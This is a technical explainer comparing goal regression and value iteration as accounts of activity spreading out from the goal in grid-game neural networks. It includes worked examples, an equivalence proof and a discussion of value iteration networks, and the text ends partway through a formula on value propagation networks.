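# Telling value propagation from goal regression in neural networks

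## What are goal regression and value iteration?

In some neural networks that play grid games, activity begins at the goal's location and spreads to neighboring squares, then to more distant ones, over successive updates. Goal-anchored spread is a neutral name for this pattern. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid but can never pull them. In the early moves of some levels, part of the network's planned route for a box grew backward from a target.

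On one reading, the network plans by goal regression. It starts from the goal and replaces it, one action at a time, with the conditions that must hold before that action. On the other, it does something like value iteration. It repeatedly updates a number for every location, using the numbers of the locations one step away, until the numbers stop changing. Each number then measures how good its location is for reaching the goal.

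Researchers who have studied the internals of such networks use terms from both goal regression and value iteration. Bush and colleagues describe a search that runs backward from targets and forward from boxes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of a Sokoban network with the same architecture. They also describe pieces of path that grow from both ends, and add that the activations resemble a value function, though with important differences.

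### States, goals, plans and policies

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. In a maze, the state is just the agent's square. In Sokoban, it also includes the positions of the boxes. A board with 30 open squares and four interchangeable boxes has over 700,000 states, since the boxes can stand in 27,405 arrangements and each leaves 26 squares for the agent. So assigning a number to every state means assigning one to every square in a maze, but it takes far more numbers than there are squares in Sokoban.

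A goal is a condition that a state can meet, such as "every box stands on a target". Usually many states meet it, since in this example the agent can be anywhere. A plan is a sequence of actions that should achieve the goal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states that no sensible plan would pass through.

### Goal regression

Pollock (1998), in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, traces goal regression back at least to Aristotle. To achieve a goal, a planner finds an action that would achieve it under certain circumstances, makes those circumstances the new subgoal, and repeats this until the subgoals already hold. In Pollock's example, the goal is to start a fire. Lighting a match would start one if the planner has a match and tinder, so having a match and having tinder become the subgoals.

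A program that does this needs a description of each action. The usual format goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, and it has three parts: the preconditions, which must hold before the action; the added facts, which the action makes true; and the deleted facts, which it makes false. Let *g* be a set of facts that should hold, and *a* an action. Regressing *g* through *a* gives

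(*g* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

The new goal consists of the facts in *g* that *a* does not add, together with the preconditions of *a*. The step is valid only if *a* adds at least one fact in *g* and deletes none. An action that adds no fact in *g* contributes nothing, and deleting one would make *g* false immediately afterwards.

Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a target on square 4. The facts can follow the ASP Competition's *Sokoban* (2013), a version of the puzzle written for a contest between automated solvers. The goal is a single fact, "box on 4". One action that adds it is the push to the right from 3 to 4:

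- Preconditions: agent on 2, box on 3, square 4 clear.
- Added facts: agent on 3, box on 4, square 2 clear.
- Deleted facts: agent on 2, box on 3, square 4 clear.

The push adds the goal fact and deletes no part of the goal, so the step is allowed. Its preconditions replace the whole original goal: agent on 2, box on 3, and square 4 clear. Regressing this subgoal through the push from 2 to 3 gives a new one: agent on 1, box on 2, and squares 3 and 4 clear. The required position of the box has gone from 4 to 3 to 2, so marking it on the board would produce marks that spread back from the target. But each subgoal also requires the agent to be behind the box and the way ahead to be clear.

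On an open floor, a box can reach a target from any of four sides, so regression branches and becomes a search. *Regression Planning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, presents this search as a graph whose nodes are subgoals and whose arcs are actions. The search starts at the goal and stops at the first subgoal that is already true in the initial state. The plan is the sequence of actions from that subgoal back to the goal. The graph is the same for every initial state. The initial state only determines when the search can stop and helps suggest which subgoals to try first.

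Regression can also determine the order in which actions must happen. Suppose that squares 3 and 4 of the corridor are both targets, and that the goal is a red box on 4 and a blue box on 3. If the push of the red box onto 4 came last, the blue box would already have to be on 3, but the red box would also have to be there just before the push. No such state exists, so the red box must go first. The textbook's version of the rule includes a check for such contradictions, though according to the textbook, the action definitions do not always reveal which subgoals are unachievable.

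### Value iteration

Value iteration works with rewards instead of facts. A reward is a number that the agent receives for taking an action in a state. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward. Zhang and Zhang (1997) represent a goal with a special action that declares the goal reached. The agent can take this action only once. It earns a reward of 1 in the goal state, and all other rewards are zero.

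The core of the method is the Bellman backup, one update of one state's value:

new *V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ]

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over all next states. The update adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, then keeps the largest total. Value iteration repeats this for every state until a full round changes no value by more than a small threshold. The starting values can be anything. Each round shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size, so all starting points converge on the same answer.

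If all values start at zero, value iteration spreads them outward from the goal. With γ = 0.9, the goal gets a value of 1 in the first round, its neighbours get 0.9 in the second, the squares beyond them get 0.81 in the third, and so on. In early rounds the values far from the goal are still zero, and in later rounds the values near it have stopped changing. Zhang and Zhang used this to save computation by skipping any state whose successors barely changed in the previous round. A refined version, which also handles states in order of their distance from the goal, converged about six times faster than plain value iteration on their largest navigation problem.

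Most grid games allow something simpler. If every move has a certain outcome and costs 1, one can minimise cost instead of maximising reward and drop the discount. The backup becomes

*D*(goal) = 0, and *D*(*s*) = 1 + the smallest *D* among the squares one move from *s*

The result is a distance field, a map that gives each location a number that depends on its path distance from the goal. LaValle (2020), in *Wavefront propagation algorithms*, builds it in layers: the goal squares form the first wavefront, their unexplored neighbours get cost 1, the unexplored neighbours of those get 2, and squares that no wavefront reaches get infinity. For a small maze with the goal in the top right corner and # for walls, the finished map looks like this:

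```
7  6  #  0
6  5  #  1
5  4  3  2
```

The cell marked 6 in the top row is two columns from the goal in a straight line, but reaching the goal from there takes six moves. Replacing each *D* with γ^*D* gives the discounted values, which decrease as *D* increases. When γ is 0.9, the 6 becomes about 0.53.

### From a map or a plan to an action

The readout is the part of a network that turns a map or a stored plan into the next action, and it works differently in the two methods. With a plan, the readout finds the current step and executes it. A distance field contains no actions, so the readout compares the neighbouring squares and chooses the move to the one with the lowest number. From the 6 in the top row, the agent can move left to a 7 or down to a 5. It moves down along the wall, although this takes it farther from the goal in a straight line. The network doesn't store the whole route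 anywhere. Even so, *Computing navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) treats such a map and a policy as interchangeable, because either can be recovered from the other.

An action-value field, or Q function in reinforcement learning, gives each location one number per action. Each number is the bracketed total in the Bellman backup before the maximum is taken. The readout can therefore pick a direction from the four numbers on the agent's own square, without comparing neighbouring squares.

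If the agent is knocked two squares off its route, a plan may have no instruction for its new position, while a completed field has one for every position from which the goal is reachable. However, a plan can record why a step is included. Pollock's plans contain links that show which later step an earlier one is meant to make possible, information that a value such as 0.53 doesn't contain. Despite these differences, the two computations can reach the same squares in the same order in a plain maze.

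### The parts of the network

A convolution computes a new number for each square of the board from the numbers on that square and its immediate surroundings. It uses the same small block of weights, called the kernel, at every position. A channel is one board-shaped grid of these numbers, and each layer in both Sokoban networks has 32 channels. A recurrent update recomputes the network's stored activations, called its hidden state, from their previous values and the current input, using the same weights each time. A tick is one pass of this computation, and a network may run several ticks before each action. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed has three layers and runs three ticks per action, so it performs nine layers of computation before each one.

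A 3×3 kernel carries influence one square per application. Unless the network has some shortcut across the board, anything it computes from the target's location will reach nearby squares before distant ones, whether the numbers stand for distances, planned pushes or neither. A Bellman backup on a grid fits this wiring because it needs only neighbouring values, but a rule that extends a path by one square fits it too, so one should be cautious about treating a spreading wave as evidence for either.

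Researchers use probes and interventions to find out what the numbers represent. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes that take the 32 numbers at a single square and predict the direction in which the next box will leave that square, or "never" if none will. Probes that also received the eight surrounding squares did hardly better, so the information is at the square itself. Taufeeque and colleagues often did not need probes, because many single channels are active exactly where a box or the agent is due to move in a particular direction. They call these path channels.

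A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. To guard against this, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's input, activations or weights made to observe their effects. For example, Bush and colleagues added the vector that a probe had learned for "down" or "never" to the activations at a chosen square and watched where the agent went.

### What hangs on the reading

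The two methods should handle new layouts somewhat differently. If the network computes a distance field by a correct local rule, its updates should correct the distances around a new wall, and the agent can then find its way from any square, given enough updates (a square 40 moves from the goal needs about 40 rounds if each round carries values one square). If the network builds a plan by regression, it should also handle new layouts as long as it has the conditions of each action right, but it may hold nothing useful about squares off the routes under consideration, and a displaced agent may have to wait for a new plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, extended a trained network to puzzles much larger than any in its training, which counts against the network relying on a memory of familiar layouts but is consistent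 with either method.

Value maps and stored plans also differ in what one would change inside the network to redirect the agent. In a value map, one would move the source by holding the high value on a different square while the updates carry it outward, so that agents on all sides turn toward that square. A brief edit halfway along the route should disappear, because the next updates recompute that value from its neighbours. In a stored plan, one would edit the steps, erasing the moves along one route and writing in the first move of another. Bush and colleagues did roughly this, writing "never" along a short route and a direction at the start of a longer one, and the agent usually took the longer one. An action-value field would respond to the same edit in much the same way, at least on the squares where the edit stays in force, so success of this kind shows that the activations guide the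 agent but not which of the two computations produced them.

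## When are goal regression and value iteration the same computation?

If every move is deterministic and counts as one step, each round of goal regression can give the same information as the same round of value iteration. For this to happen, the planner has to regress the goal through every action, not just a promising one, and keep everything it finds. A maze has moves of this kind, which is why a spreading wave in a maze is so hard to interpret.

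### The sets and the distances

Let *S*₀ be the set of goal states. Each later set keeps the states of the one before and adds every state from which one action leads there:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ { *s* : some action takes *s* into *S*ₖ }

This is regression through all actions at once. *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (Gretton and Thiébaux, 2004) defines the regression of a condition through an action as a condition that holds before the action if and only if the original holds after it. So each regression finds exactly the states from which that action makes the condition true. The STRIPS rule skips actions that add no fact in the subgoal, but this loses no states, because regressing through such an action would give the old subgoal plus some preconditions, and any state that meets these is already in *S*ₖ.

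Let dist(*s*) be the smallest number of moves from *s* to a goal. We show by induction that *S*ₖ contains exactly the states with dist(*s*) ≤ *k*. For *k* = 0 this is true because only goal states are zero moves from a goal. Suppose it is true for some *k*. Every state in *S*ₖ₊₁ is at most *k* + 1 moves from a goal, because it either was already in *S*ₖ or has a move into *S*ₖ. Conversely, if a state is exactly *k* + 1 moves away, the first move of a shortest route leads to a state *k* moves away. That second state is in *S*ₖ, so the next round adds the first. The claim therefore holds for *k* + 1, and so for every *k*.

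Value iteration starts the distance field at 0 on the goals and infinity elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the backup *D*(*s*) = 1 + the smallest *D* one move away. After *k* rounds, every state with dist(*s*) ≤ *k* has its correct distance and every other state is still at infinity. The proof is a similar induction. In round *k* + 1, a state *k* + 1 moves from the goals has a neighbour at *k* and none lower, so it gets *k* + 1. A state farther out has only neighbours at infinity, so it stays at infinity. So *S*ₖ is the set of states with finite values after *k* rounds. The sets also determine the distances, because dist(*s*) is the index of the first set that contains *s*.

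Here is a 4 by 4 grid with the goal on d4 and a wall of three squares, and next to it the finished distance field:

```
a4  b4  c4  d4        3  2  1  0
a3  ##  ##  d3        4  #  #  1
a2  b2  ##  d2        5  6  #  2
a1  b1  c1  d1        6  5  4  3
```

| Round *k* | Squares that regression adds | Size of *S*ₖ | Distance that value iteration gives them | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
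| 0 | d4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | c4, d3 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | b4, d2 | 5 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | a4, d1 | 7 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 4 | a3, c1 | 9 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | a2, b1 | 11 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 6 | a1, b2 | 13 | 6 | 0.53 |

Activity spreads around the wall in both directions. A seventh round adds no squares and changes no numbers. Someone who saw only which squares were active after each round could not tell which algorithm was running.

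Whether the two computations match depends on the starting values. If the distance field starts at 0 everywhere instead of infinity, the number on a square after *k* rounds is the smaller of *k* and its true distance. Every square except the goal then changes in the first round, so no front of activity crosses the board. Correct values still spread outward, because the squares nearest the goal reach their true distances and stop changing first.

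The equivalence also requires every action to have the same cost, because regression groups states by the number of actions needed to reach the goal, while value iteration computes the cost of reaching it. *Explanation-Based Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich and Flann, 1997) uses a maze where a robot can take one step at a cost of 1 or slide to the next wall at a cost of 3. If the goal is two squares away and against a wall, the robot can reach it in one slide, so exhaustive regression puts the robot's square in *S*₁. But the lowest-cost route is two single steps, at a total cost of 2.

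Goal regression and value iteration also differ when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that is carrying both coffee and mail and has one action left. Delivering the mail always works and gives a reward of 1. Delivering the coffee gives a reward of 3 but works only 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.9. Both goals are one action away, so a set of "states one action away" can't rank them. The Bellman backup ranks them by expected reward and selects the mail.

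### Regressing whole groups of states

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks wrote their survey to connect AI planning with Markov decision processes, which are made up of states, actions, probabilities and rewards and are the usual setting for value iteration. They treat a goal as a division of all states into those with positive value and those with zero value, and each regression step redraws the boundary between them.

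A typical regression planner regresses the goal through only one action at a time, so a state outside the resulting set may still be able to reach the goal by another route. For this reason, Boutilier and colleagues say that the analogy between regression and a value function "is not exact". Regressing through all actions and taking the union of the results makes it exact. Each round then takes more computation, but the planner never has to backtrack and it finds a shortest plan.

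To extend goal regression to rewards and chance, we first group states by immediate reward instead of dividing them into goal and non-goal. We then work backward to find which states have the same value with one step to go, then two, and so on. If an action's outcome is uncertain, regression has to find the conditions under which the action reaches each group with each probability. Boutilier and colleagues present this method, decision-theoretic regression, as a generalisation of goal regression. Applying it repeatedly is called symbolic dynamic programming.

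Khardon and Sanner (2017), in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, work through one round for a delivery problem with boxes, trucks and cities. The agent earns 10 at each step when some box is in Paris. Unloading a box works 90% of the time if the box is on a truck and the truck is in the right city, and γ is 0.9. A Bellman backup for "unload" goes like this:

1. Regress "some box is in Paris" through both outcomes. If the unloading succeeds, the condition beforehand is "some box is already in Paris, or the box being unloaded is on a truck in Paris". If it fails, only the first half remains.
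2. Weight the outcomes by their probabilities. The expected reward at the next step is 10 if a box is already in Paris, 9 if the agent is unloading one there, and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply by 0.9 and add the immediate reward. The three totals are 19, 8.1 and 0.
4. Choose the best box and truck, so that "this box on this truck" becomes "some box on some truck". Then keep the best total over all actions. In this round no other action beats unloading.

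The result is a value function with three lines. The calculation never lists individual states, and the answer holds for any number of boxes, trucks and cities. Yet Khardon and Sanner point out that each such round, which uses regression to compute the backup, is equivalent to one round of value iteration.

How much this saves depends on how many states share a value. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) stores the groups as the leaves of a decision tree and computes once per leaf. On one problem with 1.7 million states, the survey reports a tree with 40,000 leaves, and a later, more compact diagram showed that the value function had 178 distinct values. When every state had a different value, building the trees made the program about 100 times slower than a standard method. A maze is close to this bad case. In the grid above,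 13 squares have seven different distances, and the squares that share a distance are usually on opposite sides of the wall, so the shortest description of a group is a list of its squares.

Later work extends the idea to first-order decision processes, whose descriptions can use phrases such as "some box" and "every block" without naming the objects. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) gave a version of value iteration that doesn't list states or actions. Sanner's doctoral thesis (2008) proved this approach correct with respect to the ordinary decision process in which the objects are named. An exact solution of this kind can cover boards and warehouses of every size, which a table of numbers cannot.

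In practice the formulas grow very quickly. Gretton and Thiébaux added simplification rules and a theorem prover, but still found the method impractical after three or four rounds on standard planning problems. They attributed much of the difficulty to the maximisation step, which has to combine formulas that are already complicated. Regression without that step was fast. In a block-stacking problem, they could regress the reward conditions 100 steps back in under a minute. Most of the computation therefore went into comparing the alternatives, rather than into the backward step that the two methods share. As of 2017, Khardon and Sanner knew of no general exact solution for problems that also give a separate reward for each box or let boxes disappear at random.

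### Differences that survive

Each algorithm has a version that can imitate the other, so a difference between the usual versions doesn't prove much. A difference matters more if it would remain in other versions.

Regression usually stores conditions that cover many states, and value iteration usually stores a number for each state. But neither has to. Symbolic dynamic programming attaches numbers to conditions, and a regression planner in a maze has only conditions like "agent on a2", which cover one state each. The choice can greatly affect the amount of computation. Dietterich and Flann computed the values of a chess endgame, king against king and rook, both ways. It took 706,584 useful backups position by position and 13,619 with regions of positions, partly because 18,704 winning positions fitted into three regions.

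A planner usually expands a few promising subgoals, while textbook value iteration updates every state in every round. This difference also depends on the version of each method. Value iteration still converges if it updates states in an irregular order, as long as each state gets enough updates. Prioritized sweeping, for example, always updates the state whose value could change the most. Exhaustive regression, in turn, expands every subgoal.

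**Dependence on the start.** Value iteration can stop as soon as it reaches the start, just as regression does. Boutilier and colleagues note that on a classical planning problem, this happens in the first round that gives the start a positive value. With the agent on a3 in the grid above, both methods could stop after round 4, having found nothing for a2, b1, a1 or b2. So an empty region far from the goal doesn't rule out value iteration, which, like a plan, can leave an agent without guidance if it is moved there.

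The need for magnitudes comes closest to an essential difference between the two computations. A Bellman backup needs them because it takes the largest of several totals, whereas a plan only needs to link a condition to the action to take when it holds. Dietterich and Flann's experiments show why storing values can matter. One of their learners regressed the goal through the actions of a route it had found and stored an action for each region, without a value. When it later found a better route, it could not tell that the route was better, so it kept the old rule, and its performance levelled off well short of the best possible. A learner that stored both a value and an action for each region reached the best policy. Breadth-first regression with equal action costs can do without stored values only because the order in which it discovers regions already ranks them by distance from the goal.

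**A solution or a fixed point.** When to stop is a matter of choice, but repeated backups can correct errors, which a finished plan can't do. Suppose the distance field of the 4 by 4 grid has settled and someone changes the 6 on b2 to a 0. The next round restores b2 to 6, but its neighbours a2 and b1 use the false 0 and drop to 1. The error keeps spreading, but the false value rises by 1 with each move, so after *t* rounds no square can have a false value below *t*. No true distance here exceeds 6, so the whole map is correct again after six rounds. If someone wrongly adds b2 to *S*₀ instead, the error is permanent, because the sets only grow. A wrong step in a stored plan also stays there until something checks it. Experiments can use this difference as long as the network is still updating its map.

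### A goal with two conditions

A map of a maze can represent every state, because only the agent's square matters. When the goal has two conditions, describing a state takes more than one square, so a map of single squares no longer matches what regression does.

In the office robot example, we now assume that every delivery succeeds. The goal is that nobody is waiting for coffee and no mail is waiting. Regressing through the mail delivery replaces the second condition with "the robot has the mail" and keeps the first. Regressing through the coffee delivery then replaces the first condition with "the robot has the coffee". The subgoal is now for the robot to have both at once. If it can carry both, the plan is easy to complete. The robot gets the coffee, picks up the mail, delivers the coffee, and then delivers the mail.

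Now suppose the robot can carry only one thing and drops whatever it is holding when it picks up another. Then no action can lead to the subgoal. As Boutilier and colleagues explain, the planner has to backtrack, and eventually it will find that no plan can end with the two deliveries in a row. The robot has to deliver one item before picking up the other. The subgoal exposes the conflict, as it did with the red and blue boxes, because it keeps both requirements together. Separate distance fields for the two deliveries would not show it. Values can handle such cases if the states are rich enough. For instance, *Hierarchical Explanation-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends Dietterich and Flann's method to tasks where the agent has to choose the order of its subgoals. The extended method can learn optimal policies in some of these tasks even when the subgoals interact weakly.

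A map of single squares goes wrong when the agent needs a key to get through a door. For example, suppose a corridor has five squares, with a key on square 1, a locked door on square 4 and the goal on square 5. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto square 1, and can enter square 4 only if it has the key.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal with the key | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
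| Moves to the goal without the key | – | 5 | 6 | – | – |

On square 3, an agent with the key should go right and an agent without it should go left. If each square has only one number, a readout that compares the numbers on the neighboring squares will make the same choice in both cases, whatever the numbers are, so it must be wrong in one case.

Regression gives these subgoals in order: on 5, on 4, on 3 with the key, on 2 with the key, on 1 with the key, on 2, on 3. Marked on the board, they run left from 5 to 1 and then back to 3. Value iteration over pairs of a square and a key status reaches the same pairs in the same order, so the proof still applies. The original map left out the key status, and adding a second map for "no key" fixes this.

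With boxes, such a repair requires many more values. On a board of 64 open squares, two interchangeable boxes can occupy 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs of squares. The agent can be on any of the other 62 squares, which makes 124,992 states. A network layer with 32 board-shaped channels has 2,048 numbers for this board, about one for every 61 states. With four interchangeable boxes there are over 38 million states. The layer therefore can't store a separate value for every state, although it might compress the values or treat the boxes one at a time. Finding out what trained Sokoban networks do would take experiments.

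Treating the boxes one at a time can give wrong answers. For example, a single row might have targets on squares 3 and 10, boxes on 4 and 6, and the agent on 5. A map of the distance to the nearest target gives the boxes distances of 1 and 3, for a total of 4 pushes, but it sends both boxes to square 3, where only one fits. The joint solution with the fewest pushes takes 5, one to the left for the first box and four to the right for the second. Regressing the goal "a box on 3 and a box on 10" through the final push to the right gives a subgoal that still includes "a box on 3".

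Regression avoids storing a number for every state, but it may have to search through a huge number of conditions. Planning with descriptions of this kind is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that planning time grows exponentially with the number of facts in the worst case.

### Is the distinction only verbal?

Dietterich and Flann regard both methods as fundamentally one process, which passes information backward from the goal. A sceptic could go further and argue that the question this leaves about neural networks is only one of vocabulary:

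1. When every move is certain and costs 1, exhaustive regression and value iteration give the same information in every round.
2. When costs, rewards or chance matter, decision-theoretic regression carries out the Bellman backup, so value iteration is still a form of regression.
3. For each difference that remains, there is a version of one algorithm that lacks it.
4. If two names fit the same computation, and no difference separates all versions of one from all versions of the other, then choosing a name is only a choice of words.
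5. So it is only a choice of words whether a network does goal regression or value iteration.

The proof establishes that goal regression and value iteration are equivalent in the simple case, as long as both use the same states. It doesn't show that a map over squares is equivalent to regression over pairs of box positions.

The appeal to decision-theoretic regression is weaker than it looks, because that method adds to regression a maximum over magnitudes, which an ordinary regression planner doesn't have. Gretton and Thiébaux's experience suggests that this addition is substantial. One can call the combined method regression, but the word then means something different from what it meant in the original question.

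Versions of each algorithm differ in format, update order and stopping rule, but less in what they must store. Value iteration needs magnitudes to compare. Without links to actions, goal regression still identifies which states can reach the goal, but it no longer contains a plan.

The argument fails mainly because it starts from a claim about families of algorithms and concludes that the difference is only a choice of words, even for a particular trained network. Such a network has specific activations, which either rank the squares off the route or don't, and which either specify a direction or require the readout to compare neighbouring squares. They may or may not change when a second box moves. These properties determine what happens when someone edits an activation, whatever we call them.

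In the simplest case, a network marks each square of a maze in the round whose number equals the square's distance from the goal, and stores nothing else. Exhaustive regression and value iteration describe this network equally well. No further fact would make one name right, and "goal-anchored spread" is just as informative as either. Other cases may be mixed. Dietterich and Flann's best learner stored both a value and an action for every region, and if a network does something similar, each name would correctly describe part of it.

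## How do value iteration networks spread value outward from a goal?

A value iteration network is a neural network whose wiring can carry out value iteration. Training sets the rewards and the effects of actions. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design so that an agent trained on some maps could find its way on others. With suitable weights, activity in the network spreads from the goal because value iteration spreads value from the goal. The evidence is mixed on whether training produces those weights.

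### One update, step by step

The main test is a grid with randomly placed obstacles, on which the agent can move in eight directions. The network receives one channel that marks the obstacles and another that marks the goal. It then computes a move in five steps:

1. **Reward map.** Two small convolutional layers turn the obstacle and goal channels into one number per square, which serves as the reward for being there.
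2. **One channel per action.** A convolution combines the rewards and current values in the 3×3 block around each square. Each action has its own kernel, so each square gets one number per action.
3. **Maximum.** The largest of these numbers becomes the square's new value.
4. **Feedback.** The new value map goes back into step 2 together with the reward map. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 *K* times with the same weights.
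5. **Readout.** The network takes the action numbers on the agent's own square and ignores the rest of the board. A final layer turns them into a probability for each move.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

*Q*ₐ(*s*) = Σ [ *w*ₐ *R* + *u*ₐ *V* ], summed over the 3×3 block around *s*

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of *Q*ₐ(*s*)

where *R* is the reward map, *V* is the value map, and *w*ₐ and *u*ₐ are the weights that action *a* gives to each position in the block. To get a Bellman backup, set *w*ₐ to 1 at the center and 0 elsewhere, and set *u*ₐ to γ at the one position that the action leads to and 0 elsewhere. Tamar and colleagues started one of their networks from transition weights like these, for a task where the agent pushes a particle around obstacles. In the grid experiments, training had to find all the weights itself.

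The readout in step 5 uses an action-value field. For the particle, the readout instead used a 5×5 patch of the value map around the agent, which is closer to how one reads a distance field.

This example applies the hand-set weights to a row of five squares, where the agent can move left or right. The goal is square 5, with a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0, γ is 0.9, and the values start at 0.

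| Update | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 2.47 |

The front moves one square per update, as expected, but the values behind it keep growing. The network applies the same kernel to every square, so it cannot make the episode end at the goal. In its internal model, the agent can step off the goal, step back on and collect the reward again. The goal's value would settle at 5.26, but after 20 updates it is still 12% below that.

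The agent would still move toward the goal, because the values always increase toward it. But even a network with sensible weights can hold values that are neither the distances to the goal nor their discounted equivalents.

### How far value travels

A 3×3 kernel spreads value only one square per update, diagonals included, so value from a goal *L* moves away takes about *L* updates to arrive. The layers that make the reward map extend this reach by a couple of squares. Tamar and colleagues point out that a move chosen after too few updates cannot depend on where the goal is. They used *K* = 10 updates for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28.

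These update counts are enough for scattered obstacles but not for every maze. A winding corridor can make a route through a 16×16 grid more than 100 moves long, and after 20 updates, information about the goal would not have reached most of that route.

*Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) varied *K*, the number of updates, for value iteration networks on 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions. With 3×3 kernels and 5 updates, the network found a shortest route from 55.6% of squares. This rose to 79.0% with 10 updates and 93.4% with 20, then fell to 71.2% with 30. The drop probably has more to do with unstable training, which was common in these networks, than with how far value could spread.

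How fast value spreads depends mostly on how the network is connected. A wider kernel carries value farther per update. An 11×11 kernel moves it five squares at a time, and a network with one reached 86.6% with 5 updates. Tamar and colleagues instead ran value iteration on a half-resolution copy of the map first and passed the result to the full-sized network. On 28×28 maps, this cut *K* from 36 to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%.

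### What training achieved

Tamar and colleagues trained their networks on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest routes on each. The only training signal was the correct next move. They then let the agent walk on new maps and counted a run as a success if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

For comparison, "Value Iteration Networks" trains two networks without a repeated update. One is an ordinary convolutional network with five convolutional layers, and the other is a fully convolutional network whose first layer spans the whole board.

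| Map | *K* | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The fully convolutional network's first layer carries the goal's location to every square at once, so its failures don't come from distant squares lacking that information. On the largest maps it predicted 9% of single moves wrong, against 11% for the value iteration network, yet it completed far fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the value iteration network makes its errors on less important parts of the route. Some of those errors may also be harmless, because a map can have several shortest routes and the training data contain only one.

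The gap was larger when the networks learned by trial and error instead of from examples of correct moves. On 16×16 maps, the value iteration network trained this way reached the goal 82.5% of the time. The convolutional network reached it 33.1% of the time, even though it trained for twice as many iterations.

Tamar and colleagues tested whether depth alone could explain the advantage by giving each of the *K* updates its own weights. On 16×16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. The network with separate weights can represent everything that the original can, so it probably did worse because it had to learn a similar rule 20 times. This is good evidence that reusing one local rule helps, but weaker evidence for the Bellman backup in particular, since other local rules would benefit from reuse too.

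### A wall with a price

Tamar and colleagues also plotted the learned reward and value maps for a sample grid. The reward was strongly positive at the goal, strongly negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else. The values peaked at the goal and rose toward it around the obstacles. This looks like value iteration, but values can rise in the right direction without being correct.

The negative rewards also show how the network handles walls. In a real maze, a move into a wall is impossible. A convolution that uses the same kernel everywhere can't represent this, so the network's internal model includes moves through walls and has to penalize them heavily. Lee and colleagues found the same large negative rewards in their own trained network, and describe them as a workaround. They conclude that these networks cannot solve a maze the way value iteration on the true model does.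 Even a network that performs value iteration perfectly is solving an open grid where some squares carry large penalties, rather than the actual maze.

The workaround can fail on larger maps. Suppose an ordinary step has a penalty of 1 and entering a wall square has a penalty of 20. If the agent and the goal are on opposite sides of a wall one square thick, going straight through has a total penalty of 21, so the values lead around the wall only if the detour takes fewer than 21 steps. On small training maps every detour might be that short, and nothing in training would then increase the wall penalty.

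*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes a maze where a value iteration network's value map has a local peak away from the goal. The agent gets stuck there because it always moves toward higher values. The true values of a maze cannot have such a peak, because every square from which the goal is reachable has a neighbour one move closer. On the same maze, Ishida's own variant, CALVIN, has no false peaks and gives the walls low values. This single example does not show how often the error occurs.

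Later designs let the transition weights differ between squares. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for mazes of 100×100 squares. Both limits matter in mazes that large, because the routes and detours are long.

### Value propagation networks

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, replaced the price of a wall with a barrier. In their max-propagation module, or MVProp, a small network assigns two numbers to each square: a reward *r* and a propagation factor *p* between 0 and 1. The values start at *r*, and every update applies

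*V*(*s*) ← max( *V*(*s*), max over neighbours *s′* of [ *r*(*s*) + *p*(*s*) ( *V*(*s′*) − *r*(*s*) ) ] )

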